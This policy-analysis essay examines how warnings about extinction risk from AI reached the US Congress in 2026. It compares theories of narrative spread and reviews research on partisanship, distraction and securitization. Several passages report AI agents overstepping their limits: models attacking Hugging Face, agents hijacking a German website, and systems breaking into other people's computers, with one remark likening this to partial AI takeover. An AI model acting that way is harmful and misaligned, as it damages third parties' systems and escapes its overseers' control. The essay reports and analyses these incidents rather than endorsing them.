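| Account | Pattern it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Smooth, S-shaped growth | Growth that suddenly speeds up |
| Policy windows | Long quiet, then a jump | Steady growth, or attention that ignores elections and calendars |
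| Organized carriers | Shared wording and the same few witnesses | Many unconnected sources with different wording |
| Response to evidence | Attention rises and falls with capabilities and incidents | Big incidents that officials ignore |

The accounts overlap. For example, an AI system that escapes a test is both evidence and a possible focusing event, and a carrier may tell Congress about it.

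### Contagion and the jump of 2023

Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The increase looks much more like a jump than an S-curve.

In the epidemic model, the number of people telling a story grows fastest, in percentage terms, at the start. Witness numbers grew by an average of 29 percent a year between 2017 and 2022, and then by more than 600 percent in a single year. Contagion at a constant rate can't produce that acceleration, so something outside the model must have caused it. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

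However, the count covers every AI topic, and committees choose whom to invite. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas, the largest being general AI governance (113 witnesses) and national security and defense (74). None is for catastrophic risk, so the data show how attention to AI grew but not how much of it concerned extinction risk.

Contagion does better at explaining a few days of activity on social media. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. But views don't measure retelling, and one post that reaches millions is closer to a broadcast. The same article notes that the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had raised alarms before Coxon. None of them prompted a comparable week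 of activity in Congress. Coxon's wording may have been unusually contagious, but changed circumstances seem a likelier explanation because AI systems had been breaking into other people's computers over the summer.

### A window for talk, but not for law

Two of Kingdon's three conditions were in place in September 2026, since members of Congress saw a problem and had several bills ready. Bernie Sanders, Ted Lieu and Ted Cruz's group had proposals, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

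Favorable political conditions were missing. The president opposed regulation, and an election was eight weeks away. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the election was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, still planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. He thought no other AI bill could pass before the election, and probably not after it either. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had told them no committee would act before the election. Cruz said the parties had not agreed on a bill.

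The window account is too easy to apply afterwards, because one can always say the window was open if a bill passed and closed if it failed. A fair test needs a forecast made in advance. Irwin (2026) made one in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published on 4 September, four days before Coxon's post. Irwin argued that Congress would do nothing because the Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six, and members were busy with a budget bill, the Iran war and their own campaigns. Irwin expected attention to go to data centers and surveillance cameras, the issues voters were focused on.

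Irwin was right about laws but wrong about attention, because dozens of members were talking about extinction within a week. The calendar seems to determine what Congress passes much more than what its members talk about.

The attention also lasted longer than the window. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members previewing their AI plans for the Congress that convenes in January. House Democrats have prepared a select committee on AI with the power to summon witnesses, although Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist it. The proposed committee fits Baumgartner and Jones, who expect a burst of attention to leave behind new institutions that keep attention on an issue, because it would hold hearings on AI even in months when nothing alarming happened.

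### Did Congress react to the incidents or to the warnings?

AI companies began disclosing serious incidents in July 2026, and the insiders' warnings came in September. If officials respond to evidence, Congress should have reacted to the incidents before the warnings came.

| Date | What happened | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI's experimental models attack Hugging Face | Sanders, Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each call for hearings; 20 representatives sign a letter asking for them |
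| 3–4 September | OpenAI releases Astra; Reuters reveals that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Sanders and Casar announce their ban; no committee moves to hold a hearing |
| 8–11 September | Coxon and two Anthropic researchers warn of extinction | Dozens of members call for action; Senate talks on a safety bill speed up; Hawley plans an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
| 16–29 September | No comparable event | Senate talks stall |

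The warnings drew responses from a much larger group than the incidents did. The August recess explains less of this difference than it seems to. Congressional staff told Irwin that the requests for hearings had been lost because of the recess, but the Senate was still away on 8 September, and senators responded to Coxon anyway.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the fourth account, in which attention follows the severity of events. An attack on a real company is more concrete than a researcher's opinion about the end of the decade. The longer record is also evidence against this version, because AI models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025 while the number of witnesses fell by 22 percent.

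But the two triggers are difficult to separate. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) presents the warnings as following "AI agents going rogue" and the departure of safety experts. Hawley's 16-question letter to OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack, but Hawley sent it in the week of the warnings. A resignation can also be evidence. Coxon gave up equity to speak, and a legislator who can't judge a technical report can reasonably learn something from that.

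The Senate bill also had mixed origins. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people with knowledge of the talks who said that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. But on 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, and the word "reemerge" suggests that the talks had probably begun before the post. The resignation probably revived a negotiation and gave it a deadline.

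The most likely explanation is that the incidents made the warnings believable, and the warnings turned a story about computer security into one about human survival. Researchers could check this by coding whether each member's statement from that week cites an incident, a warning or both.

Researchers would need to date incidents by when they became public. The German website incident happened in May, but Congress couldn't respond until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks by then. A study that used the May date would wrongly find that Congress ignored the incident for four months. Evidence about AI reaches officials mostly when a company discloses it or a reporter finds it, so even the fourth account depends on carriers.

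### Who carries the story

The best data on carriers are Stanford HAI's figures for where congressional witnesses work.

| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
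| 119th (2025 only) | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, but "other" is slightly larger. The percentages imply that 38 of the 102 witnesses in 2025 were from industry and 39 were in "other". The 2017–18 percentages are based on very few people and are consistent with 3 industry witnesses out of 23. The percentages for both periods also imply that the number of academics rose from about 6 in 2017–18 to 15 in 2025, although their share fell.

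Companies clearly have more chances to tell Congress their story than they used to. The table doesn't show which story they tell, because Anthropic's Jack Clark and a lobbyist who thinks extinction is science fiction would both count as industry. It also lists employers rather than names, so it can't show whether the same few people keep coming back, as the carrier account predicts.

Individual cases suggest that some thinkers whose ideas shape research on AI also influence politicians directly. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper on interest rates borrowed its idea of advanced AI from three thinkers, including Ajeya Cotra. In 2026 Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Irwin reports that her post and one by another commentator got Sanders's attention, and Sanders responded by calling for a pause and a ban. Sanders then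 planned a closed briefing for lawmakers with Cotra, Hinton, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023.

Funders support some of the people who carry AI risk narratives into government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, was paying through an intermediary for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety, which wrote the 2023 extinction statement, also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. Its drafting role is stronger evidence of influence than a lobbying budget, because the group that spread the narrative also worked on an official text.

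Others spent money to stop the AI risk narrative from spreading. In 2024, Politico described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its message was that AI is mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China. Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said he would need to know what the threat was before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the House AI task force with Lieu, said colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

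The lobbying may have changed minds, but Lieu's request was also reasonable. The incidents of summer 2026 were the kind of answer he had asked for, and by September he was promoting a kill-switch bill.

LaCasse reports that on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". That phrase is distinctive enough to trace. If it appears in members' later statements, the email is a better explanation than contagion.

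Being close to political leaders doesn't guarantee that someone can persuade them of a narrative. Bareis and colleagues cite Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance, as ways the extinction narrative reached the center of US policy. But Trump calls the narrative a hoax, and Andreessen's firm belonged to the campaign against it.

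### How an AI issue becomes partisan

Once officials notice a story, party loyalty affects what they do with it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in US states between 2019 and 2022, when AI was so new that neither party was identified with it, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 legislators from 44 states replied, and 65 percent of those who replied were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all legislators.

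The parties agreed on general statements. About 65 percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between parties, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans regarded AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. They disagreed on methods, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Because so few legislators replied, the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that legislators who answer surveys about AI differ from those who don't.

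Jacobson and colleagues also traced four laws through hearings and votes.

A 2019 Idaho bill required makers of pretrial risk software, which predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, to open it to public inspection. The sponsor, a Republican, first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents called this a "solution in search of a problem", so he argued for transparency instead and dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. One of its strongest supporters was the trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened.

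In 2019, Illinois passed a law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Both parties supported it. A 2021 amendment asked some employers to report applicants' race, and a small bloc of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for big changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. A year later the state restricted how police and schools use facial recognition. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, the software's makers had little lobbying experience, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for the new bill.

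Jacobson and colleagues identify four things from these cases that can trigger partisanship: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. Skilled sponsors choose the area with the least conflict, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's sponsors, for example, combined policing with education, which loosened the parties' usual positions on crime.

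The study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how partisanship stops a bill from passing, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of four triggers. It also predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover extinction risk. But the pattern it found fits September 2026 fairly well. Extinction is a new and general problem that neither party owns, and members of both said they were alarmed. They divided over which policy tool to use, and the senators' talks ran into trouble over how far to go. Alarm in both parties is therefore a poor predictor of a bipartisan bill.

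### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction narrative often say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) more hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders focus their proposals on future AI.
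2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its two premises. Swoboda and colleagues challenge both. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

On (a), investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a better explanation for that, and the money could also fund work on present harms. On (b), executives in many industries take a prominent part in policy debates, usually to play down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. On (c), companies seem at least as worried about present embarrassments. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and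 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. On (d), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 while signing laws against deepfakes.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. Worry about extinction can lead people to look at AI's other risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

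Their replies to (a) and (b) are strong. The reply to (d) relies on a few examples from 2024 and is less convincing now, because members of Congress have since proposed several bills aimed at future AI. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, though the argument should be judged on its premises.

The dispute over whether attention is zero-sum is partly about whether to measure it in hours or as a share of the debate on AI. Suppose a legislature spends 10 hours on AI one year, 9 on present harms and 1 on extinction, and 20 hours the next, 12 on present harms and 8 on extinction. Present harms fall from 90 to 60 percent of the debate but gain three hours, so a critic could accurately cite the falling share and a defender the rising hours. The ten extra hours still had to come from somewhere, possibly from debate on housing or schools.

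Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract individuals from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, and participants worried more about present harms throughout. In the University of Zurich's summary, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

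These experiments are good evidence about how readers respond to a few headlines, but weak evidence about committees, which have fixed hours and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers would need to record how committees, regulators and funders divide their time and money between extinction risk and documented harms, before and after a surge of extinction talk.

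### Does treating AI as a security threat lock in bad policy?

In political science, securitization means persuading an audience that an issue threatens the survival of something valuable, so that emergency measures seem justified. Critics worry because such measures tend to involve secrecy and fewer checks on power.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 US texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They distinguish a threat logic, which has an enemy and calls for exceptional action, from a risk logic, which deals with possible future harm through precaution and regulation. They argue that the risk logic leads to more lasting and cooperative policy, and that AI should be part of ordinary policymaking.

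The researchers marked passages with codes and counted how often two codes occurred together. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". In this sample, militarized language appeared alongside talk of rivals such as China, while talk of catastrophe appeared alongside talk of regulation. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that critics of securitization should worry more about the race frame than about the extinction narrative. The two can combine, as they did when a House committee on China discussed losing control of AI.

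Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers and argue that catastrophic narratives create "political lock-in effects", meaning that early decisions based on speculation become hard to reverse. They cite SB 1047, whose text referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They want regulators to look instead at how AI is built into society now, including who owns the infrastructure.

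Attention-grabbing narratives about AI risk seem to have led to little lasting policy in the United States. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI, and his administration renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is still plausible that policy attention becomes locked in once an agency exists, because an agency with staff and a budget will defend its purpose, but these cases mostly point against it.

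The reply to the critics is that good policy requires attention to real dangers, and that ordinary politics may be too slow for this one. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Risk is usually measured as loss multiplied by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of time in hearings. Bareis and colleagues would answer that nobody can establish that probability, and that a large enough imagined loss can make any policy look worthwhile.

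The disagreement is therefore about how likely the danger is and how much warning there would be. If early failures are small and visible, as the 2026 incidents were, regulators can learn from them as they usually do. They can't do this if the first serious failure could be so severe that there is no chance to recover. Studies of narratives can't determine which of these is true.

### Why spread says nothing about truth

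Shiller concluded that an idea's reach is no proof of its correctness. Spread is evidence of truth only if true stories of that kind spread better than false ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after seeing the spread = odds before × P(spread if true) / P(spread if false)

If someone thinks a claim has a 5 percent chance of being true and then sees it reach 100 million people, their estimate should stay at 5 percent if a false claim would have spread just as easily. If true claims are twice as likely to spread that far, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. A frightening claim about the end of the world is likely to spread well whether or not it is true, so its reach should probably change the estimate very little.

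By the same reasoning, critics who trace the extinction narrative to science fiction, a wealthy foundation or a company that benefits from seeming powerful explain why people repeat the claim, but don't show that it is false. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the equivalent point about security, that portraying something as a threat can persuade people whether or not the danger exists. The same applies to the boom narrative, since a central bank chair's belief in a productivity surge doesn't make workers more productive.

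Attention can also change the evidence that people later use to judge a claim. When officials pay for more testing and demand more disclosure, they learn of incidents that would once have stayed inside a company. The number of known incidents then rises even if AI systems are no more dangerous, and each new report gives someone a reason to repeat the claim. To tell whether the danger is growing, researchers need a rate, such as failures per thousand tests of the same kind, that doesn't rise just because more people are looking.
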